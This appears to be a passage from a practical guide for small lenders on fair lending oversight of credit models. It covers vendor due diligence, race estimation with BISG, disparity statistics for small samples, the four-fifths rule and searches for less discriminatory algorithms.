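These tools also depend on each other. The purchased score determines the applicant's row in the pricing grid and may also be an input to the underwriting model. One mistake in a credit report could therefore lower her chance of approval and raise her rate. The agencies call this aggregate risk, and a bank that examines each tool separately would miss it.

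No regulator says how often to test each tier. A sensible schedule for high-scrutiny tools would be a review before first use, then a comparison of groups every year and whenever the version or a cutoff changes. For the medium tier, the bank could check inputs and a sample of discounts each year and run a full comparison every two or three years. If either check finds a large difference, the tool moves up a tier.

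### Responsibility for a purchased model

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, explains how banks should manage vendors, from planning and due diligence through the contract and ongoing monitoring to termination. It calls for the strictest oversight of critical activities, which may include any with "significant customer impacts". A vendor model that denies loans by itself would seem to qualify, even if the bank uses it for only a small dollar amount of lending.

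Before signing, the bank should consider whether the vendor can comply with the law, how it has responded to past compliance problems, and whether it has identified possible harm to consumers. The bank should do this even if it has used the vendor for years. If the vendor refuses to share information, the agencies advise the bank to record what is missing and assess the risk. The bank can then look for other evidence, monitor the product more closely or choose another vendor.

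The agencies followed up with a guide for community banks, announced in the OCC's *Third-Party Relationships* (2024), that gives examples and questions for each stage of a relationship. The guide is voluntary, covers banks with up to $10 billion in assets and offers no safe harbor, according to RegAlert's *SR 24-2* (2024). The agencies' joint announcement, published by the Federal Reserve (2024), mentions laws "designed to protect consumers" among those a bank must obey when it uses a vendor, and these plainly include fair lending laws.

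The 2026 model guidance adds that a bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and compare the model's predictions with actual results. The agencies admit that the bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. Since companies that only sell credit scores fall outside the fair lending regime, a small lender may only be able to make them cooperate through its contract.

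### What to ask the vendor for

Vendors commonly treat a model's weights and training data as trade secrets. They may also withhold their fair lending tests, especially if lawyers commissioned them, and any fairer versions of the model they built and rejected. A vendor's refusal to list the model's inputs or say whether it has ever compared results across groups is more worrying than a refusal to share source code, which few small lenders could use.

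| Ask for | What it tells the lender | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, version, training dates and type of borrower | Whether the model suits the lender's loans | Compare predicted and actual defaults on past loans |
| A complete list of inputs | Whether any could stand in for race or another protected characteristic | Get written confirmation that it does not use ZIP code, school, language or similar data |
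| The latest validation report | How well the model ranks borrowers and where it fails | Ask for a summary by an outside reviewer |
| The latest fair lending test | Which groups, version and cutoff the vendor tested, and the size of any gap | Compare outcomes for the lender's own applicants |
| Alternatives the vendor considered | Whether a model with a smaller gap was available | Ask for any other version the vendor sells and score past applicants with both |
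| The method for choosing reason codes | Whether denial notices are likely to be accurate | Have the vendor rescore sample applications |

A lender that builds its own model should record the same information during development. Someone other than the developer should review the model, but the reviewer can be another employee of the lender.

The contract should cover what happens after the sale. The lender needs the right to:

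1. Receive the score, inputs and reason codes for every applicant, including those it denied, and keep them until ECOA's time limit for suing has passed.
2. Compare outcomes by group and show the results to regulators and courts.
3. Get notice of a new version before it goes live, with time to test it.
4. Get the vendor's help with an examination, a complaint or a lawsuit.
5. Leave without penalty if the vendor will not fix a serious problem.

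The lender should also read the vendor contract's limit on damages. These contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The terms probably vary, but a cap like that would leave a bank paying $30,000 a year in fees with almost the whole cost of a lawsuit.

A $600 million bank may not get all of these terms. The 2023 guidance suggests that banks can gain leverage by negotiating as a group, and lets them share due diligence if they respect antitrust law. Each bank must still judge whether the shared findings fit its own use of the product. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that the OCC has also asked community banks about their experience with core processors and other vendors. If the lender signs without a term it wanted,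 it should keep a record of the vendor's refusal. In New Jersey, that record could help show that the lender took "reasonable steps" to check a purchased score.

### Why a national test may not describe local applicants

Vendors often answer questions about bias with results from a test on a large national sample. These results are useful evidence about the score, especially for a lender with too few applicants to measure much on its own. But the vendor may have used a different cutoff from the lender's, and the gap between groups depends heavily on the cutoff.

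Suppose white applicants in the national sample average 700 and Hispanic applicants 680, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 points. At a cutoff of 620, about 91 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of Hispanic applicants pass. At 680, about 63 percent and 50 percent pass. Raising the cutoff alone lowers the Hispanic approval rate from more than nine-tenths of the white rate to less than four-fifths.

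Local applicants can differ from the national sample too. If many of a bank's Hispanic applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories, their average score might be 660, and only 37 percent of them would pass a cutoff of 680. A credit union that serves one employer could find a smaller gap than the vendor did, because its members have similar jobs and pay.

The vendor's test may also have left out people with too little credit history to score, whom the lender rejects under a fixed rule. No test of the score can show what happens when loan officers override it. The lender should at least ask the vendor to repeat the national test at the lender's cutoff, which takes little work once the vendor has the data. The lender can then compare the result with its own approvals and denials.

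## Measure differences between groups

A lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can compare approval rates between groups, but for most loans federal law stops it from asking. Mortgage lenders do collect this information. Other lenders usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, then look for gaps in approvals, scores and prices. Errors in the estimates can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, and a lender with few applicants often cannot tell a real gap from chance.

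### When a lender may ask

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are:

- Mortgage lenders have to ask about race, ethnicity and sex on many home loans.
- Any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance with ECOA. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal.
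- Some business lenders will have to ask small firms about their owners from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 2023 version of this rule started at 100 loans a year, but the 2026 version has a 1,000-loan threshold (Warrant's *CFPB finalizes a narrower section 1071 rule*), so it will reach few small lenders.
- A lender may ask in order to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. This exception matters less since the CFPB barred lenders from defining such programs by race, color, national origin or sex.
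- A court order or a settlement with an enforcement agency can also authorize the questions.

Lenders rarely use the second exception, though it would seem to solve the problem. Black and colleagues found that lenders generally have no self-reported race data outside mortgages. Regulators accepted estimates of race, which gave lenders a reason not to ask applicants.

Lenders are allowed to ask applicants their age and normally have every applicant's date of birth, so they can compare older and younger applicants without estimating age. Regulation B defines "elderly" as 62 or older, which makes 62 a natural dividing line. Lenders can estimate sex from first names, as the CFPB has done with Social Security records. There is no comparable method for religion or disability.

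### What mortgage data supply

The CFPB explains in its 2026 notice that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to collect and report data on their lending. The data cover loans a lender made or bought and applications that did not lead to a loan (CFPB (2025)), so they include the denials needed to calculate an approval rate. Since the data are public, a lender can also compare itself with others in its market.

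For 2026, banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less are exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). That probably includes close to half of all credit unions. But the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* still requires exempt lenders to request an applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, marital status and age when the loan is mainly to buy or refinance a principal residence. This second rule doesn't cover home improvement loans or most home equity lines.

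Even these data include guesses, because when someone applies in person or by video call and declines to give their race, ethnicity or sex, the lender must note it from appearance or surname as far as it can. Applicants who mail in a form may leave the questions blank. A lender should count the blanks before it compares groups, especially if denied applicants left more of them.

### Estimating race with BISG

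For other loans, most lenders use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study differences in health care. It starts with how common each race is among people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where she lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

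Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is the surname and g is the neighborhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that neighborhood. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Her neighborhood is home to 0.0003 of the country's Black adults and 0.0001 of its white adults. The calculation is

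0.4 × 0.0003 / (0.4 × 0.0003 + 0.6 × 0.0001) = 0.00012 / 0.00018 = 0.67

Her address raises the probability that she is Black from 40 to 67 percent. If the two neighborhood figures were reversed, her address would lower it to 18 percent. A common mistake is to use the share of the neighborhood that is Black, which gives the wrong answer in this formula.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how its staff did this in practice:

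1. Clean up the surnames by removing titles and suffixes such as "Jr."
2. Look up each surname in the census list, which had 151,671 names and covered about 90 percent of the population. For example, 73 percent of people named Smith are white.
3. Match each address to a census block group, or to a ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
4. Combine the two with the formula to get a probability for each of six groups.

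The CFPB dropped applicants whose surname was not on the list or whose address it could not place, about 12 percent of its test sample. These people are not a random selection. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census files leave out many rarer minority surnames. The CFPB published its code, which a lender can run for free, but matching the addresses requires separate software. The agency never required lenders to use BISG.

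### How accurate the estimates are

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well BISG's estimates separate members of a group from everyone else. For Black applicants, it is the chance that BISG assigns a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant who is not Black. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

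| Group | Correlation with reported race | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| White | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Multiracial | 0.05 | 0.68 |

BISG is therefore almost useless for the last two groups. Lenders near a reservation should not rely on it to find out how they treat Native American applicants.

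Overall accuracy can be misleading. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer model, reports that BISG had a 15.1 percent error rate on Florida voter records. But about 83 percent of the mortgage applicants in the CFPB's data were white, so labeling all of them white would have produced an error rate of only about 17 percent.

BISG estimates are weakest for Black borrowers, where lenders most need them. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, compared BISG with the self-reported race of small-business owners who borrowed from the government's pandemic loan program. For Black borrowers, it made more than twice as many errors as correct identifications. One source of error is that Black and white Americans share many surnames. Of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, only Jackson is held mostly by Black people, at 53 percent. The researchers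 also assigned each borrower's race by a random draw weighted by the BISG probabilities, which adds errors.

They then looked at about 12,000 applicants to an online loan marketplace, using photographs to classify race. Lenders approved 6.2 percent of Black applicants and 8.5 percent of other applicants, a ratio of 0.73. When race was estimated with BISG instead, the rates were 7.0 and 8.3 percent, a ratio of 0.84. BISG therefore understated the gap, at 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.3. The sample included only applicants with a matching LinkedIn profile, so the error may be a different size for a credit union's members.

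BISG can also exaggerate a gap. The CFPB relied on it in car loan cases that began with a $98 million settlement with Ally in 2013. A study by the consulting firm CRA for the industry then found that BISG inflated the gap in interest paid by African American borrowers by 87 percent, the trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported. The industry had an interest in this result, but *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018), by an OCC researcher, also found that BISG tended to overstate gaps in mortgage data, according to Xin and colleagues.

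Both errors have plausible explanations. When BISG puts white applicants in the Black group and Black applicants in the white group, the two groups' averages move closer together. But BISG also tends to misclassify Black people in affluent neighborhoods as white. If those applicants are more likely to be approved than other Black applicants, the estimated approval rate for Black applicants is too low, and the gap widens. A lender cannot know in advance which effect will be larger. If it also makes mortgages, it can get a rough idea of the error among its own customers by running BISG on its mortgage applicants and comparing the results with the race they reported.

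### From probabilities to approval rates

A lender still has to turn the probabilities into approval rates for each group. Suppose it has 200 applicants who are all either Black or white. BISG gives half of them an 80 percent probability of being Black, and the lender approves 64 of these 100. It gives the other half a 10 percent probability, and the lender approves 78. There are three common ways to proceed:

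| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: assign anyone with a probability of at least 80 percent to that group | 64% | 78% | 0.82 |
| Weighting: count each person partly in each group | 66% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Regression: solve for the rates that would produce both results | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

The regression solves two equations for the groups' true approval rates, B and W: 0.8B + 0.2W = 64 percent and 0.1B + 0.9W = 78 percent. The only solution is B = 60 percent and W = 80 percent. The other methods understate the gap because they mix people from both groups.

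A threshold also leaves people out. When the CFPB counted only applicants with at least an 80 percent probability of being Hispanic, it got 8,314 people, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. About 1,100 of the 8,314 were not Hispanic.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) tested the regression method on partly simulated mortgage data from Los Angeles. It used surnames without addresses and adjusted the starting probabilities for income, because mortgage applicants differ from the general population. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 under standard weighting. The researchers work for Stratyfy, a software company. Lenders have not yet shown that the method works as well on car loans.

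The regression assumes that among people of the same race, approval does not depend on surname or address. This assumption often fails because people in richer neighborhoods tend to have better credit, whatever their race. Leaving out the address helps but makes the results noisier. With very few applicants, the regression can produce an approval rate above 100 percent. BIRDiE, a related method from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), relies on a similar assumption about surnames but can account for location.

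Another version of BISG adds first names, but the list it usually relies on has only 4,250. Greenwald and colleagues checked seven distinctively Black first names from earlier research and found only two on the list. Ordinary BISG is a reasonable start for a small lender if the lender calculates the gap between groups by both weighting and regression and reports both results. If the results differ widely, the lender should not treat either as precise.

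### Reviewing the inputs

Before measuring outcomes, many lenders check whether any input to the model could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Black and colleagues describe two steps. First, someone reads the list of inputs and asks whether each has an obvious connection to creditworthiness. Then an analyst measures how closely each input tracks a protected group, for instance by its correlation with the BISG probabilities. A former regulator told the researchers that lenders often sort the inputs into three lists:

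| List | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Not allowed in the model | Preferred language |
| Yellow | Needs further analysis | College attended |
| Green | Clear and defensible connection to credit | Late payments in the past year |

Testing whether an input predicts default within each group is more useful than testing whether it correlates with group membership. Correlation alone does not make an input improper, since late payments, for example, may be more common in one group and still predict default for everyone.

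Suppose a model gives a worse score to people in certain ZIP codes. Of 1,000 white borrowers, 100 live in those ZIP codes, and 4 percent default both there and elsewhere. Of 1,000 Black borrowers, 600 live there, and 8 percent default in both places. Across all borrowers, the default rate is 7.4 percent in those ZIP codes and 5.2 percent elsewhere, but only because Black borrowers make up a larger share of the people living there. The lender should remove the input because it predicts default only as a proxy for race.

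Reviewing inputs one at a time can miss combinations that predict race. To find them, an analyst can train a second model to predict estimated race from all the inputs. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the inputs contain little information about race. A high AUC is harder to interpret, because ordinary credit data often predict race to some extent and the credit model may not use that information.

A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that the institution often skips statistical testing when a model uses only standard credit data. But ordinary inputs can still disadvantage a group, as Massachusetts alleged about the Cohort Default Rate in the Earnest case.

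### Three measures of a gap

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) suits decisions with two outcomes, such as approval and denial:

AIR = protected group's approval rate / comparison group's approval rate

If a lender approves 60 percent of Hispanic applicants and 75 percent of white applicants, the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.80. The lender should decide beforehand how to count withdrawn and incomplete applications, since that choice can change the result. The AIR can look reassuring when a lender approves almost everyone. If it approves 94 percent of one group and 98 percent of another, the AIR is 0.96, but the first group is denied three times as often as the second.

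The standardized mean difference (SMD) suits scores and prices, which can take many values:

SMD = (protected group's average − comparison group's average) / standard deviation

In the example of a national score test, white applicants averaged 700 and Hispanic applicants 680, with a standard deviation of 60. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is −20 / 60, or −0.33. For interest rates, a positive SMD is unfavorable. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a lender compare gaps on scores with different scales, but the result doesn't show what a gap costs in dollars. The SMD also reflects the whole range of scores, while a denial depends only on whether an applicant's score meets the cutoff.

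A marginal effect is the difference in outcome associated with belonging to a group, usually after accounting for other facts about the applicants. For approvals, the analyst fits a logistic regression like the one behind a scorecard, with p as the probability of approval:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The equation then predicts each applicant's chance of approval twice, once as a member of the group and once as a non-member. The marginal effect is the average difference between the two predictions. If group membership is the only fact in the equation, the marginal effect equals the gap in approval rates, which is 15 percentage points in the AIR example.

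For prices, a linear regression is easier to read:

interest rate = a + b × group + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

Here b is the marginal effect. Suppose women's interest rates are 0.40 percentage points higher than men's on average, but only 0.12 points higher than those of men with the same credit score, loan amount and term. On an $18,000 car loan over five years, the 0.12-point difference adds about $60 in interest.

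The result depends on which facts the analyst includes. An analyst testing whether loan officers give men larger discounts should include the credit score, because the officers did not choose it, but must leave it out when testing whether the score itself disadvantages women. If a model never uses sex, accounting for all of its inputs will leave almost no marginal effect of sex, however wide the gap in approvals, so lenders can hide a disparity this way without meaning to.

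Xin and colleagues show that putting race labels estimated by BISG into a regression makes each group's result a mixture of several groups' results, even when most of the labels are right. Using BISG's probabilities directly avoids assigning each person to a single group, but the assumptions behind the regression method still apply.

A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution uses a different kind of test. It compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with past default rates, and regards the model as low risk if the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the historical one. This can catch a model that overstates one group's risk. But lenders only see defaults among people they approved, and an accurate model can still have a wide gap between groups that another model would reduce.

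### When the numbers are small

Two lenders can have the same AIR but very different amounts of evidence of a disparity. The larger lender below has four times as many applicants in each group as the smaller one, and both know their applicants' ethnicity.

| | Larger lender | Smaller lender |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 360 of 480 | 90 of 120 |
| Hispanic applicants approved | 36 of 60 | 9 of 15 |
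| AIR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| z | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Exact test | 2% | 23% |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the AIR | 0.65 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 1.22 |

The z statistic divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, p is the approval rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. For the larger lender, z is 0.15 / 0.061, or about 2.5. Analysts conventionally call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

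The z formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable with few applicants. Fisher's exact test remains reliable, and free software can run it. By this test, if the smaller lender's 99 approvals were assigned at random among its 135 applicants, a split at least this uneven would occur 23 percent of the time. At the lender's overall approval rate, 11 of the 15 Hispanic applicants would have been approved, two more than actually were.

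That does not clear the smaller lender. If its white approval rate stayed the same, it would have to approve only 7 of the 15 Hispanic applicants before the test found a significant gap, an AIR of 0.62. The confidence interval makes this easier to see. The lender's data are consistent with a Hispanic approval rate barely half the white rate and with one that is considerably higher. To calculate the interval, take the logarithm of the AIR, add and subtract

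1.96 × √(1/a₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/a₂ − 1/n₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of approvals, and convert the two results back. This too is only approximate for 15 people. Neither the test nor the interval accounts for errors in estimated race, so a lender using BISG knows even less than these figures suggest.

In a large lender's data, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 50,000 white applicants and 25,000 Hispanic ones, approval rates of 75 and 74 percent give a z-statistic of about 3, although the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.99. Lenders therefore usually check whether a gap is large enough to matter as well as whether it is statistically significant. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a lender runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level and no real gaps exist, it has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant result.

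### Pooling several years

The simplest remedy for small numbers is to wait for more data. If the smaller lender had the same results four years in a row, its combined numbers would match the larger lender's, with a z of 2.5. But it would have spent four years denying people before it found the problem, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Pooling years can also create a gap that doesn't appear in any single year. Suppose a lender approves 90 percent of both groups in the first year, then raises its cutoff and approves 50 percent of both in the second. It has 100 white applicants each year, but 10 Hispanic applicants in the first year and 40 in the second. Over both years, it approved 70 percent of white applicants and 58 percent of Hispanic applicants, an AIR of 0.83, even though the groups had equal approval rates each year. Pooled figures can also hide a real gap.

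To avoid this problem, the lender can compare the groups within each year and then combine the comparisons. For each year, the Mantel-Haenszel test subtracts the number of approvals a group would have received at that year's overall rate from the number it received, then adds up the differences across years. In this example, the differences are all zero. The lender should use the same approach when it pools data from different branches, products or versions of a model.

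### Comparing matched files

A lender with six Hispanic denials can read all six files. Matched-file review looks for applicants with similar qualifications who received different treatment:

1. Choose one product and one period in which the lender's rules did not change.
2. Pull the files of denied applicants from the protected group, starting with those closest to approval.
3. For each one, find approved applicants from the comparison group whose scores, debts and income were similar or worse.
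4. Compare the outcome and how staff handled the application. For example, a loan officer may have asked one applicant for proof of overtime pay and denied the other without asking.
5. Ask the person who made the decision to explain any difference, and check the explanation against the file.

The interagency examination procedures allow examiners to use surnames as a stand-in for ethnicity and first names for sex when they choose files, as the CFPB noted in its paper on BISG. A small lender can do the same. The reviewer should also record pairs in which the protected applicant did better, or the results will include only differences that suggest discrimination.

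Comparing one pair of files can reveal disparate treatment that no statistical test would detect among 15 applicants. But if a model makes every decision, similar files will get similar results, so the comparison will not reveal a disparate impact, even a severe one. File comparison also misses people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying. Reviewers cannot match an applicant whose file resembles nobody else's, a common problem at lenders with only a few dozen applications a year.

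### The four-fifths rule

Many lenders compare their AIR with 0.80. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They may still act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one if it is based on very few people.

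The rule does not appear in ECOA or Regulation B and was not designed for credit. Its standing in employment law is also uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment discrimination statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed to rescind them (Maurer, 2026, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*). The commission has said that rescinding the part on how employers justify their tests would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines (National Law Review).

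A single decision can change whether a small lender passes the rule. If the lender with 15 Hispanic applicants had approved one fewer of them, its AIR would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.71, and one more approval would have raised it to 0.89. A mortgage lender that approves 98 percent of white applicants, meanwhile, could deny more than a fifth of its Black applicants and still pass. Lenders that want a threshold for credit have to choose and justify their own.

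## Look for a model with a smaller gap

A lender that finds a gap between groups can check whether another model or policy would narrow it with little loss of accuracy. This search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) can range from moving a cutoff in a spreadsheet to training thousands of models. The result depends heavily on how much accuracy the lender is willing to give up. In three years of testing, the online lender Upstart and the monitor it had accepted never settled how much that should be. Lawyers also disagree about whether a lender may use race data in the search.

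### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

Suppose two models each approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the approved borrowers default under either model. The models agree on 650 of the approvals, but each also approves 50 people the other rejects. The first model's 50 include 5 Black applicants, and the second's include 15. If the first model approves 120 of 200 Black applicants and 580 of 800 white applicants, the second approves 130 and 570. The second model's adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the first, with the same number of defaults.

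Credit data contain many overlapping inputs, so a training program can often use different inputs to produce models with similar overall accuracy. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Even the random numbers used to build decision trees can change who gets approved.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that because many different models can perform equally well, developers have a good chance of finding one that is fairer. The *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Consumer Reports and Consumer Federation of America, 2024) urged the CFPB to declare that ECOA requires robust searches for such models. The CFPB never wrote that duty into Regulation B, and since the regulation's 2026 amendment, the reasons to search come mainly from the Fair Housing Act and state law.

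### Four ways to search

**A lender can change a cutoff or policy rule.** In the earlier example of a national score test, lowering the cutoff from 680 to 660 would raise the AIR for Hispanic applicants from 0.79 to 0.84. The lender would probably have more defaults, which it might offset with smaller loans for everyone near the cutoff. It has no repayment records for people it used to reject, so it should move the cutoff in small steps. The new cutoff has to apply to everyone, because a lower one for Hispanic applicants alone would be disparate treatment.

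**An analyst can drop one input at a time**, refitting the model without it and recording the AUC and AIR. If an input adds only 0.001 to the AUC but lowers the AIR by 0.03, the lender has a good reason to consider removing it. This method can miss overlapping inputs, because dropping one of two similar inputs may change nothing if the other carries the same information, while dropping both might narrow the gap. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so a thorough search needs software.

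The developer can **retrain the model with many settings**, varying the number or depth of its decision trees, the random seed or the sample of past borrowers. The developer then discards the models that predict too poorly and picks the one with the smallest gap from the rest. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests first comparing different types of model, such as logistic regression and random forests (collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined). It recommends this for organizations with few resources because it takes less work than tuning one type exhaustively.

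**Train with a fairness term.** Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A fairness term adds a penalty for the gap between groups:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero produces an ordinary model, and higher values put more weight on narrowing the gap. In one version, adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the score, and training penalizes the credit model when the prediction is right. Another version, distribution matching, makes the groups' scores more alike. Samad and colleagues report that distribution matching cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13 percent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Most of these researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns for these searches.

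| Method | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Change a cutoff or rule | Past applicants' scores, decisions and estimated groups, with default rates by score | Spreadsheet |
| Drop one variable at a time | All of the above, plus every input and each borrower's repayment record | Fitting a regression |
| Retrain with many settings | The same, with enough loans to set some aside for selection and testing | Data science, with access to the training code |
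| Train with a fairness term | The same, with group estimates for the borrowers in the training data | Machine-learning engineering and legal advice |

All four methods share a weakness. If the lender's old model wrongly rejected good borrowers from one group, the repayment records may not show the mistake.

### How the permitted loss decides the winner

Suppose a search leaves a lender with three models. The last column shows what the AIR means for applicants, assuming that each model approves 60 percent of white applicants.

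| Model | AUC | AIR | Approvals per 1,000 Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.740 | 0.80 | 480 |
| B | 0.737 | 0.84 | 504 |
| C | 0.728 | 0.88 | 528 |

If the lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it keeps A. If it accepts a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC, the minimum AUC is 0.735 and it chooses B. If it accepts a relative loss of up to 2 percent, the minimum is 0.740 × 0.98, or about 0.725, and it chooses C.

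The result of the 2 percent rule also depends on how the lender measures accuracy. Many lenders use the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1 and is zero for a model no better than chance. By that measure A scores 0.480, B 0.474 and C 0.456. C is 5 percent worse than A, so a lender following the 2 percent rule would choose B. A lender should therefore write down both the measure and the permitted loss before it sees the candidates, so that it can't choose a rule to get the model it already wanted.

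The differences may also be too small to measure. With 2,000 past loans and 100 defaults, the standard error of an AUC near 0.74 is about 0.03, ten times the difference between A and B. Comparing the models on the same loans removes much of that noise, but probably not enough to tell A and B apart.

### What the mathematics says about the limits

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) first prove that good results on existing data are not enough to show that a model is a less discriminatory algorithm. If no two applicants are identical, there is always a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap between groups on another. The rule approves only those who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second. No lender would use it, but it would pass a test based only on those two measurements. Laufer and colleagues therefore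 define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants. A plaintiff's elaborate neural network might beat a bank's simple regression on past data but do worse on next year's applicants.

They also ask when accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves. (This λ is the relative cost of approving defaulters.) A rule with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than

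U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, r₁ and r₂ are their repayment rates, where r₁ is the higher rate, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who repay and who default. If 95 percent of 800 white applicants and 90 percent of 200 Black applicants would repay, and λ is 1, the limit is about 0.96. A credit model with an AUC of 0.74 typically reaches about 0.35.

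A lender therefore cannot defend a gap just by saying that the groups repay at different rates. But the theorem does not guarantee that the lender can build the better model, because the proof assumes a rule that can separate individuals who will repay from those who won't, and no real set of inputs allows that.

Finding the best alternative model is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that always finds it quickly. Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the best one as it likes. A real lender has less information, but the result weakens the excuse that the search takes too much computation.

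### When to stop and why to use fresh data

A lender can always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when the expected improvement from another model is worth less than the cost of training it. The lender doesn't know that expected improvement, but it can calculate an upper limit:

1. **Limit the chance of improvement.** After t models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)). For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05.
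2. **Limit the size of the improvement.** Without further assumptions, the next model could at most eliminate the remaining gap.
3. **Multiply the two** and stop once the result falls below the cost of a model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit.

After a lender has tried 61 models, the chance that another one will have a smaller gap is at most 11 percent. If the best model so far has a 10-point gap in approval rates, one more model would reduce it by at most 1.1 points on average. After 1,000 models, it would reduce the same gap by at most about 0.1 points on average.

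This guarantee can be expensive. Suppose training and checking a model costs $100, and the lender values each one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000, so its stopping threshold is 0.1 points. The lender would spend nearly $100,000 before the method allowed it to stop, although closing the entire gap would be worth only $10,000 to it. In tests on public income, employment and mortgage data, the gains became small much sooner. After about 60 models, another one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent.

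Those tests also support the idea of multiplicity. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percent among the retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. Each model cost about $0.00004 in computing, but used a sample of only 3,000 people. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger datasets common in the industry. A small lender's dataset may be closer in size to theirs, but its small size also makes the lender's measurements noisier.

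The model that scores best in a search usually looks better than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true AIR of 0.80, and each measurement is typically off by 0.03 due to chance. If the errors are independent, the best model will appear to have an AIR of about 0.875. Models tested on the same applicants share some of their errors, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

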